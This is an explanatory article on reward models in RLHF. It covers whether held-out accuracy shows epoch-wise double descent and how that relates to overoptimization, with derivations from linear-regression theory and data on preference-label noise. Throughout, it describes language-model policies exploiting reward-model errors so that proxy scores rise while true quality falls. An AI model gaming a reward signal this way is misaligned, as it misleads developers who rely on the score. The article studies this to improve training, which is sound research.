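# Do reward models show epoch-wise double descent, and what would it mean for overoptimization?

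## Reward models, overoptimization and double descent

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score. Developers train it on comparisons in which people picked the better of two responses. They then use its scores in place of human judgment to improve a language model, a process known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score only approximates what people want, so if developers optimize the language model hard enough for high scores, its responses eventually get worse while the scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimization.

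Double descent is a separate finding about neural networks in general. A network's error on unseen data usually falls early in training and may then rise as the network starts to fit noise in its training data. In some networks, the error falls a second time if training continues. If reward models behave this way, a developer who stops training when the error first rises may be stopping too early. And if the reward model's scores become easier or harder to exploit at different times than the error rises or falls, the error is a poor guide to when to stop.

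### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The usual starting point is a language model that can already do the task. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took a model trained to summarize Reddit posts and added a final layer that outputs one number. They then trained the whole on pairs of summaries that labelers had compared. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, y_w for the response the labeler preferred and y_l for the one the labeler rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

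P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the comparisons. This is the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

If both responses get the same score, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding a constant to every score doesn't affect it. Developers usually shift the scores afterwards so that a set of reference responses averages zero.

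The standard check on a reward model is its held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparison pairs that it orders as the labels do. These accuracies look low next to those of image classifiers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labelers in the remaining group with 69.6% accuracy. But the labelers agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. When two labelers disagree, at most one of them can match the true ordering, so preference data contains a good deal of label noise, meaning training labels that contradict the ordering the model should learn.

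### Optimizing against the score

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, but the selection amounts to a new policy, and a larger n moves it further from the original. This movement is usually measured by the KL distance (Kullback-Leibler divergence), which is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over responses y to prompts x, where π is the new policy that generates the responses and π₀ is the original. It is zero when the two policies are identical.

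For best-of-n the distance has a simple formula. Rank all possible responses by score, and let u be the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given one. For an ordinary draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws its density is n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of new to old probability. The KL distance is therefore the average of log n + (n−1) log u, and since log u averages −1/n under the new density,

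KL = log n − (n−1)/n

With n = 16, the KL divergence is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With n = 1,000 it is about 5.9. Each doubling of n adds less than 0.7 nats, so best-of-n needs a very large number of samples to move far from the initial policy.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which papers had treated as exact for years, is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most pick the better output every time, so the KL distance cannot exceed log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when every response is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat. Long free-form answers mostly meet that condition, but short factual ones may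 not.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the score, so that the policy maximized

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The second term, averaged over the policy's own responses, is β times the KL distance. Stiennon and colleagues included it to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

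They also tested what happens when the penalty is weak. They trained policies with different values of β against an early version of their reward model and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Beyond a certain point, the labelers' preference for them fell while the reward model's predicted preference did not, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment.

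Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy earns higher scores from the reward model even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what people want. Overfitting can still contribute to overoptimization, because a reward model that has overfitted its training comparisons makes errors that a policy can exploit.

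### The gold reward model experiments

Plotting true quality against the amount of optimization requires fresh human judgments at every point of every curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a large reward model in place of humans, a synthetic design that most later work has copied. This gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimized policies against the small models and measured the gold score, which is the true reward in this setup.

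One of their examples shows the effect on a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10 the small reward model selected "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it selected a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris. The small model's score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score had dropped to −0.34. (At n = 30,000 the choice fell on a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, so single questions are erratic and the regularity appears only in averages.)

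Over many prompts the average gold score followed simple curves. With d for the square root of the KL distance, and the score of the starting policy set to zero, they fitted

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce it (this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient above). The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the prediction held. The reinforcement learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small distances.

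Larger reward models raised the peak gold score and lowered β, smoothly enough that the peak could be predicted for a new size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit all sizes and only β changed. More training comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. A larger policy gained less from the same reward model and peaked at almost the same KL distance. The KL penalty, meant to prevent overoptimization, did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance, and its effect resembled early stopping. Gao and colleagues warned that this last result could depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL distance is suitable only for comparing runs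 of the same method.

Suppose a reward model's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for high scores would then partly select for noise, and if the true reward and the noise had equal variance, only half of each point gained would be real. But the true reward would still never fall, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold score declines. Gao and colleagues expected the main cause to be that optimization produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are unreliable. Held-out accuracy is measured on responses similar to the training data, so it may not reflect these errors.

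Later experiments applied the same design or curves in other settings. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The pattern held when they sampled labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which made 33.6% of the labels differ from the noiseless ones.

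### Epoch-wise double descent, model-wise double descent and grokking

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again over training time, with the network and the data held fixed. The later fall is the second descent. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) named the effect in *Deep Double Descent* and showed it in image classifiers. They trained networks of one design but different widths for up to 4,000 epochs, with 20% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. In the smallest networks, test error only fell. In medium-sized networks, just large enough to fit the training set by the end, it fell and then rose, as textbooks predict. In the large networks, it fell, rose and fell again, peaking around when they first fit their training data.

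The older and better known form is model-wise double descent, in which final test error falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger, with each network trained for the same long time. Nakkiran and colleagues connected the two forms through effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit almost without error. Larger networks and longer training both raise this number, and in both cases test error tends to peak where it equals the number of examples available. Evidence for one form is still not evidence for the other. For example, Gao and colleagues found smooth improvement with reward model size, which gives no hint of model-wise double descent in the range they tested but doesn't show how any one of those models would have performed in its fiftieth epoch.

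Grokking, the third member of the family, is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic operations, such as division modulo 97, from half of the entries. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. The same run showed double descent in its loss but not in its accuracy. Validation accuracy was flat and then climbed, while validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell for a second time.

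*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) treats both effects as the same process, in which a network first learns patterns that are quick to pick up and later replaces them with ones that take longer to learn but generalize better. That may be right, but someone monitoring a training run needs to respond to the two effects differently, so it is useful to distinguish them by the shape of the curve.

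| Effect | What changes along the axis | What stays fixed | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-wise double descent | Size of the network | Data and training length | Test error falls, rises, falls |
| Epoch-wise double descent | Training time | Network and data | Test error falls, rises, falls |
| Grokking | Training time | Network and data | Test accuracy stays near chance, then climbs late |
| Overoptimization | Policy's distance from its start | Reward model | True reward rises, then falls |

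### Two clocks

The last row of the table uses a different time axis from the two rows above it, and the curves are easy to confuse because they look alike. The first axis is the reward model's training time, during which its weights change and no policy needs to exist. The second is the policy's optimization time, which researchers measure in reinforcement learning steps, in n or in KL distance. Policy optimization starts after the reward model has been trained and frozen.

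Gao and colleagues' fitted curves show how the gold score changes as a policy is optimized against a reward model. A gold score that rises and then falls is overoptimization, not double descent or the first half of it. The gold score measures the policy's quality, whereas double descent concerns the error of the network being trained. The fitted curves can have only one turning point, so once the gold score has begun to fall, they predict that further optimization will make it worse. Double descent therefore gives developers no reason to keep optimizing the policy in the hope that the score will recover.

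Aouad and colleagues varied the reward model's training time along with the amount of data. They trained for a single pass, adding prompts in a fixed order, with 600 comparisons in each update, so a reward model trained on more comparisons had also taken more steps, up to 500. The best gold score rose smoothly as comparisons and steps increased. But they never repeated a comparison, and epoch-wise double descent depends on a network returning to the same examples until it fits them, including those with wrong labels. A single pass therefore gives it little opportunity to occur.

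### The question as two curves

The question concerns two curves when time is measured in epochs of reward model training. Suppose a researcher trains one reward model for many epochs and saves a checkpoint, a copy of its weights, at regular intervals. Let r_t be the checkpoint after t epochs.

The first curve is held-out accuracy as a function of t. It shows epoch-wise double descent if accuracy rises, then falls by more than the differences between runs with different random seeds, then rises again, all while the network, the comparisons and the training settings stay the same. The second rise does not have to pass the first peak, although Nakkiran and colleagues found cases where the second descent in error ended below the first minimum. Whether accuracy passes its first peak determines whether the extra epochs are worthwhile. The second descent is also not always final. The large networks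 in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026), which generate data instead of classifying it, went through a second descent and eventually moved back towards memorizing their training set.

Held-out loss and accuracy need separate curves, partly because of the grokking runs. Another reason comes from an earlier stage of the InstructGPT work, where Ouyang and colleagues trained the starting policy on human demonstrations for 16 epochs. Its validation loss began to worsen after the first epoch, yet more epochs improved both the reward model's score and human ratings. A second descent in loss alone would be evidence about how confident the reward model is in its errors, but it would not settle whether the model orders more pairs correctly.

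The second curve is exploitability: how much true reward is lost, at a fixed amount of optimization, because the policy follows the reward model's errors. With a gold reward model G and best-of-n sampling it is easy to compute. Draw n responses, and let y_G be the one that G scores highest and y_t the one that r_t scores highest. Then

exploitability at epoch t = E[G(x, y_G) − G(x, y_t)]

An untrained reward model picks at random and loses the whole possible gain, so this curve starts high. It shows double descent if it falls, rises and falls again as t increases, with n held constant. For reinforcement learning, the comparison is between a policy trained on G and one trained on r_t, at equal KL distance. Holding the amount of optimization fixed is essential. Aouad and colleagues instead report the gold score at the best n for each reward model. That is a sensible summary of how useful a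 reward model can be, but it can hide that a checkpoint does well at n = 20 and very badly at n = 5,000. Ideally, the experiment would plot the curve at several values of n.

Held-out accuracy and exploitability can follow different curves during training. Accuracy might dip and recover while exploitability keeps rising, because the held-out pairs contain ordinary responses, whereas best-of-n sampling with a large n selects unusual ones. Accuracy might also plateau, showing no double descent, while the reward model's errors shift to responses that a policy finds more or less easily. No published run appears to have tracked both measures through long training.

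The closest the original experiments come to testing for epoch-wise double descent is a side test by Gao and colleagues. To check whether reward models trained on small data sets simply needed more steps, they trained on 2,000 comparisons for four epochs instead of one. The gold score did not change, while a single epoch on 8,000 comparisons did substantially better. The validation loss was 0.686 after one epoch on the smaller set, 0.684 after four, and 0.655 with the larger set, compared with 0.693 for chance. The test covers only two training lengths on the smaller set, with reward models that had hardly learned anything and labels without noise. Nakkiran and colleagues saw double descent most strongly when labels were noisy and training ran for hundreds or thousands of epochs, so a flat result after four epochs is weak evidence in either direction.

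## Theory: why test error can fall twice during training

Several groups have derived epoch-wise double descent in models simple enough to solve on paper, and their results show what a second descent requires. None of these models is a reward model. The results concern prediction error on new examples, so they are relevant to a reward model's held-out accuracy but not to its exploitability.

One explanation is that a network learns different features (properties of the input that help predict the label) at different speeds. The features it learns quickly begin to fit noise while the slower ones are still improving, so the combined error falls, rises and falls again. The competing explanation is that longer training lets a network fit more examples, and test error peaks when the network can only just fit its training set. The two explanations often predict the same curve, but they imply different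 ways to remove the peak.

### Linear regression under gradient descent

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, derived the effect in linear regression. Suppose each label is a weighted sum of independent features plus random noise:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + noise

Feature i has mean zero and variance λ_i, the noise has variance τ², and there are n training examples. The model is also a weighted sum. Its weights ŵ_i start at zero, and gradient descent with step size η adjusts them to reduce the squared error on the training set. If n is much larger than the number of features, the features are nearly uncorrelated in the training set too, and each weight learns almost independently of the others:

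ŵ_i(t+1) = ŵ_i(t) + η[λ_i(w_i − ŵ_i(t)) + g_i]

The term with λ_i pulls the weight towards its true value. The term g_i is the chance correlation between feature i and the noise in these particular examples, with variance λ_iτ²/n. It is the same at every step, so the weight ends up at w_i + g_i/λ_i instead of w_i. On the way there,

ŵ_i(t) = (w_i + g_i/λ_i)(1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^t)

On new examples this weight adds λ_i(w_i − ŵ_i(t))² to the squared error. Averaging over the noise gives

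λ_i w_i² (1 − ηλ_i)^(2t) + (τ²/n)(1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^t)²

For small steps, (1 − ηλ_i)^t is close to exp(−st), with s = ηλ_i. Features with the same variance learn at the same speed s, so they form a group whose errors simply add up. Let B be the group's total signal, the sum of λ_i w_i², and let V be its noise, which is τ²/n times the number of features in the group. The group then contributes

B exp(−2st) + V(1 − exp(−st))²

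to the expected test error. The first term is the part of the signal that the model hasn't learned yet, and it shrinks. The second is the noise that the model has absorbed, and it grows from zero to V. Statisticians call them bias and variance.

A single group can't produce double descent because its error is a quadratic function of exp(−st), so it falls to one minimum and then rises. The error reaches this minimum at t = ln(1 + B/V)/s, where it equals BV/(B + V) regardless of the speed s. Two groups with different speeds reach their minima at different times, which makes a second descent possible.

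Heckel and Yilmaz proved that this formula, in its exact discrete form, is close to the true error with high probability when examples greatly outnumber features. They also ran a simulation with 700 features and 4,200 examples, in which one seventh of the features learned a hundred times more slowly than the rest. The formula predicted slightly lower error than the simulation produced, but its curve had a similar shape.

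### A worked example

In an invented example, a fast group has B = 1, V = 0.5 and s = 1, and a slow group has B = 0.4, V = 0.05 and s = 0.01. With 100 fast features and 10 slow ones, a training set of 1,000 examples with a noise variance of 5 would give these values of V.

| Time t | Fast group | Slow group | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
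| 220 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

(The row for t = 5 doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.)

By t = 1.1, the fast group's contribution to test error is at its lowest, and the slow group has hardly changed. By t = 5, the fast group has fit nearly all the noise it will fit, and total test error peaks. After that, only the slow group changes. As it learns, total test error falls to 0.54, below the first minimum, then rises slightly as the slow group fits noise too.

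Without noise, both values of V are zero and the total can only fall. But the bump already disappears when the noise variance drops to about a quarter of its original value, because the slow group's steady improvement then outweighs the fast group's overfitting at every moment. Doubling the noise variance makes the bump larger. The total falls to 0.89, rises to 1.35 and then falls to 1.08, so there is still a second descent, but the model was better at the first dip.

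With the original noise, the second descent also requires the fast group to learn at least a little over three times as fast as the slow one. At smaller ratios, the two curves merge into a single fall and rise.

If training could stop each group of features at its own minimum, the error would be 0.38 (the sum of 0.33 and 0.04 before rounding), which is lower than at either dip. Heckel and Yilmaz showed that this is possible by giving each feature its own step size, chosen so that all the minima coincide. Here the slow features would need a step size 200 times larger, which would make them learn twice as fast as the fast group. Both groups would then reach their minima at t = 1.1, and the double descent would disappear. On this account, a second descent is a sign of badly matched learning speeds, and waiting for it only partly fixes the problem.

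### From regression to neural networks

A network has no fixed list of features with known variances, so extending the regression result to networks requires separate evidence. For a very wide two-layer network, Heckel and Yilmaz proved an upper bound on the test error that is also a sum of falling and rising terms. How fast each term changes depends on the step sizes and starting weights of the two layers. An upper bound can have a bump even if the error has none, so they also trained such a network. Its test error fell twice when both layers had the same step size and the same initial scale. A smaller step size for the output layer removed the bump and lowered the error.

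The labels in that experiment contained no noise. The simple formula above predicts no bump in that case, so it is too strict as a general guide. When a network cannot yet represent the true pattern, the unexplained part of the labels may act much like noise.

Heckel and Yilmaz then tested image classifiers trained with 20% random labels. In a five-layer network, the final layer learned faster than the layers below it, and slowing it down removed the double descent and lowered the best early-stopped error. In ResNet-18, a deeper standard classifier, slowing the later half of the layers also removed the double descent. This is good evidence that learning speeds matter in real networks, but the results match the formula only partly. In the five-layer network, the variance rose throughout training, as the formula predicts, but the bias fell, rose and fell again, while in the formula it can only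 fall.

Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, reached a similar explanation by a different route. They studied a linear "student" model that learns from labels produced by a linear "teacher", and they let the number of features grow in proportion to the number of examples. This covers cases in which the student can nearly fit its whole training set, which the regression formula above does not. The student's error depends on two quantities:

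error = ½(1 + Q − 2R)

R measures how well the student's weights align with the teacher's, and Q measures how large they are. Early in training, R grows quickly enough to reduce the error. Then the student overfits, as Q grows without much gain in R. Later the slow features increase R, and the error falls again.

Pezeshki and colleagues wrote their main formulas for labels without noise, and these formulas still give a second descent because the two groups of features no longer learn independently. When examples are scarce relative to features, the fast features can partly fit the signal that belongs to the slow ones. That signal acts as noise for the fast features and raises test error until the slow features fit it instead.

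The ratio of speeds, κ, affects whether a second descent appears in practice. The model shows one at κ = 100, but at κ = 100,000 the slow features are learned so slowly that the error falls, rises and stays high for any realistic length of training. A run that shows plain overfitting might therefore show a second descent if training continued far longer than is practical.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can also hide double descent. In this model, stopping at time t has almost the same effect as a penalty of strength 1/(ηt), and an explicit penalty λ adds to that. However long training continues, the student gets no further than it would have by about t = 1/(ηλ) without the penalty. Strong weight decay stops the fast features from overfitting, moderate weight decay allows that overfitting but keeps the student from learning the slow features, and only weak weight decay allows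 both descents. Pezeshki and colleagues found the same three patterns in a ResNet-18 trained for 1,000 epochs with 15% label noise, averaged over 50 random seeds. The comparison is qualitative because they measured classification error in the network and squared error in the theory.

### Effective model complexity

The competing explanation, from Nakkiran and colleagues, is based on effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. (As a rule of thumb, they allowed an average training error of 0.1.) If this number is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, anything that raises it, such as longer training, should reduce the test error. If the two numbers are close, raising effective model complexity may reduce or increase the test error.

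Nakkiran and colleagues reason that a network that can only just fit its training set has, in effect, one way to do so. Fitting even a few wrong labels then distorts everything else it has learned. A network with spare capacity has many ways to fit the same data, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels while still predicting well on other inputs. Theorists have proved a version of this argument for linear models, but Nakkiran and colleagues offer it only as an intuition for deep networks.

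This account is useful in practice because developers can observe training error, whereas learning speeds are much harder to measure in advance. Under this account, test error should peak around the time training error approaches zero, and anything that makes the training set harder to fit, such as more examples or noisier labels, should delay the peak.

But fitting the training set doesn't seem to be enough to cause a peak. Heckel and Yilmaz removed the peak by changing step sizes, and later work found other training runs that fit their data without one. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* reports a case where network size and training time don't combine into a single measure of complexity. Among its larger networks, test loss reached its first minimum after about 10,000 updates and then rose along nearly the same curve at every width. Width affected only the second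 descent, which was steeper in wider networks. If a single measure of complexity set the timing, the wider networks should have peaked earlier. These are generative networks, so the result is weaker evidence against an account of classifiers.

### How much noise a second descent needs

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, asked when a second descent occurs and when it is worth waiting for. Their linear model has D features with equal true variance and N training examples. In a finite sample some combinations of features vary more than others by chance, and gradient descent learns those first. A combination with sample variance x contributes

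u² + (c/x)(1 − u)²

to the test error, where c is the noise level and u falls from 1 to 0 as the model learns it. These are the same two terms as in the regression formula, with B = 1 and V = c/x. The noise term is largest for small x, so if noise affected every combination equally, the slowest ones would suffer most and the error would have no reason to fall late in training. Stephenson and Lee therefore assumed that noise affects only the combinations with at least average variance. Wrong labels in real data may not behave like this, and they list the right model of noise as an open question.

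With that assumption, the model has four possible outcomes, depending on the noise and on the ratio of features to examples. Test error can fall throughout training, fall and then rise for good, fall twice and end below the first dip, or fall twice and end above it. Double descent occurs only when D and N are of similar size and the noise exceeds a threshold. Above a second, higher threshold, error still falls twice but ends above the first dip, so it is better to stop training there. The worked example above has the same two thresholds, at about 0.25 and 1.5 times its original noise variance.

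Stephenson and Lee then looked for these thresholds by training ResNet-18 networks of several widths on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, with 0% to 10% of the labels randomized and ten random seeds per setting. With clean labels, test error fell throughout training. Narrow networks showed little or no double descent at any noise level. In networks of standard width, the peak in test error was no larger than the usual fluctuations at 2.5% noise, but became strong at higher noise levels. Test error was lowest at the end of training when noise was between 2.5% and 5%, but at the first dip when noise was 10%.

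These percentages don't necessarily hold in other settings. At 10% label noise, Nakkiran and colleagues saw the second descent end below the first minimum, the reverse of what Stephenson and Lee found. The thresholds evidently depend on details such as the optimizer. The linear model also predicts that double descent disappears again in large enough networks, but Stephenson and Lee did not observe this. They suggest their networks may have been too small.

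Two further experiments tested the cause directly. The first removed fine detail from the training images, keeping only the 100 strongest patterns of variation, which account for 90% of the variance. The network could still fit the altered training set, but the double descent disappeared and the test error got worse, as one would expect if the removed detail contained useful features that are slow to learn. The second experiment trained the network normally, then replaced its final layer with a formula that approximates what that layer would become after unlimited training. This removed the double descent at every noise level from 0% to 40%, and on noisy data it also gave lower error than standard training.

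So part of the rise in error seems to come from a final layer that makes poor use of what the rest of the network has learned. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) supports this with a different measurement, finding that during epoch-wise double descent, a linear probe fitted to the network's internal features classified clean labels more accurately than the network itself did. The internal features also got worse while test error was rising, so the final layer can't explain all of the rise. The double descent disappeared when the label noise was removed.

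Stephenson and Lee's final-layer procedure doesn't contradict the effective complexity hypothesis, though they describe it as a counterexample. The number of examples the procedure can fit passes the size of the training set without a peak in error, but the hypothesis predicts only that error may rise near this point. Their experiments do show that the hypothesis leaves out what determines whether the peak appears. Differences in learning speed explain this better, and they also explain why changing step sizes works.

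### Further conditions

Regression has one layer of weights, and adding a second creates another source of differences in learning speed. Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, studied networks that multiply two layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them. They chose starting weights so that the network learns each direction in the data separately. The test error is again a sum of curves, and each curve only falls, only rises, or falls and then rises.

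For double descent, they proved that at least one curve must have an inflection point, where its bend changes direction, between the earliest and the latest of the individual minima. With one layer, two directions and all weights starting at zero, the condition becomes

ln(2/ρ_fast) ≤ (λ_fast/λ_slow) ln(1/ρ_slow)

Here λ is the variance of the input in each direction, and ρ is the fraction of the final weight that is excess learned from noise. In the worked example, ρ is V/(B + V), or 1/3 for the fast group and 1/9 for the slow one. With these values, the condition holds even if both groups learn at the same speed, although the total error then falls and rises only once. The condition is therefore necessary for double descent but too weak to predict it.

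With two layers, learning speed can depend on how strongly a direction in the input correlates with the labels as well as how much the input varies in that direction. If the starting weights are small, learning in a direction can stall on an initial plateau. This allows a slow feature to begin improving only after a fast one has started to overfit, a form of double descent that one layer rules out. The network could then learn strong but rare patterns and weak but common ones at quite different times. Olmin and Lindsten also found that if the gap between directions is very large, one curve can dominate the sum and hide the double descent.

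The mix of classes in the training data may matter too. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) found epoch-wise double descent in classifiers of simulated particle collisions when some classes were much more common than others, but not when the classes were balanced. It suggests that this happens because imbalance changes how quickly the network learns each feature. However, the unbalanced dataset had 7 million events and the balanced one had 800,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

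All of these accounts assume that the model keeps learning the slow features after it has fitted the data with the fast ones, which doesn't always happen. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyzed a model with one faint feature that determines the label exactly and many irrelevant features that can fit it by coincidence. When examples outnumber the irrelevant features, the model fits most of the training data quickly and learns the faint feature much later, even without weight decay. If there are more irrelevant features than examples, the model can fit every training label using those features alone. No training error then remains to drive further learning, so accuracy on new examples ends at chance and more training can't improve it.

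This failure depends partly on the squared loss, which reaches zero when the model fits every label. Many classification losses only approach zero. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) studies a linear classifier trained with such a loss on data with no wrong labels. All the examples influence the classifier's constant term early in training, but later only those nearest the decision boundary do, and they can push the constant away from its best value for a time. The other weights keep growing, so the constant eventually stops mattering and accuracy recovers. A late recovery can therefore happen without label noise or any slow feature.

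### What follows for early stopping

A common stopping rule ends training once held-out error hasn't improved for a few epochs. In the worked example, this rule stops training soon after t = 1.1, with an error of 0.72. The error doesn't fall below that again until about t = 30, roughly 27 times as long as it took to reach the first dip. A developer would need a lot of patience, or a reason to expect a second descent, to keep training that long.

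Waiting for test error to fall again isn't always right either. With twice the noise, test error in the same example never gets as low as it did in the first dip, so stopping early is better. *Unified Neural Network Scaling Laws and Scale-time Equivalence* (2024) makes the same point geometrically for linear regression. During training, the weights follow a path, and the best time to stop is when they are closest to the true weights. Depending on the noise, that may be at the end of training or partway through.

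These cases are hard to tell apart from the early part of the curve. With both the original noise and double the noise, the error falls until about t = 1 and then rises until about t = 5. The cases differ in how much noise the fast features have absorbed and how much signal remains in the slow ones, and a developer can't determine either quantity from the held-out error while it is still rising.

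## Theory: how preference data and the Bradley-Terry loss change the picture

In the simple models above, a second descent usually requires noisy labels, useful features that the model learns at different speeds, and training that continues long after the model has begun to fit noise. Preference data is noisy enough. With enough epochs, a large reward model can probably fit every label in a typical set of comparisons, including the wrong ones, but developers usually stop after one or two. The main unknown is how quickly reward models learn different features. They might learn length and formatting early and factual accuracy late, which would favor a second descent, but this is a guess.

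Reward modeling also differs from those models in ways that affect what a developer would see. Human preference labels are noisier for some examples than for others, and the noise affects the test labels as well as the training labels. Unlike squared error, the Bradley-Terry loss can keep pushing scores apart after the model has fitted every label.

### How noisy the labels are

Asking the same person twice gives the most direct estimate of random flips. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If each judgment is wrong with probability q, independently of the other, the two agree with probability (1 − q)² + q², so 68.0% agreement corresponds to q = 0.2. When the original preference was slight, 17 of 29 judgments stayed on the same side, so q is about 0.29. Both estimates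 are rough because the sample is small and some participants may have moved to "about the same" instead of reversing their choice.

Annotators also disagree for lasting reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) found opposing preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and in 24% of those in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. A pair counts toward the 39% if even one annotator dissents, so the figure is not the rate at which individual labels are flipped. If four annotators each departed at random from a shared ordering 12% of the time, they would disagree on about as many pairs.

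Agreement also depends on the options annotators have. Human agreement was close to 80% in *TaP* (2025), which offered two responses and a tie. In *SocialArena* (2026), which had four possible labels, all three annotators agreed on only 39% of items. Much of the disagreement is mild. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the pairs that annotators judged differently involved a disagreement between a tie and a clear choice.

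A reward model trained without labeler identities can't distinguish a minority taste from a randomly flipped label, because both give similar pairs opposite labels. But taste depends on visible features of the responses, such as length, so a network can learn it if a few people supply most of the labels. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers who supplied their training data slightly better than those of new labelers.

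Even one person's inconsistent ratings can be biased in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators in one dataset rated 19.9% of similar pairs of items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, where annotators rated how harmful prompts are, the figure was 35.7%, but some of those pairs differed enough to deserve different ratings. Among pairs with the same meaning, 29% were still rated more than 15 points apart. The less consistent annotators in the second dataset also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. These are ratings of single items, so they don't give a flip rate for comparisons, but they do suggest that some errors form a pattern that a reward model can learn. Further training would not correct such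 an error, and testing on held-out labels with the same bias would not reveal it.

Noise also depends on the example. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes that annotators order a pair correctly more often when the true scores are further apart, so errors are concentrated among close pairs. In its worked case, the true scores of responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and an annotator is right with probability σ(k × gap), where k measures the annotator's sensitivity. The annotator labels 67.5% of random pairs correctly if ks = 1 and 77.8% if ks = 2.

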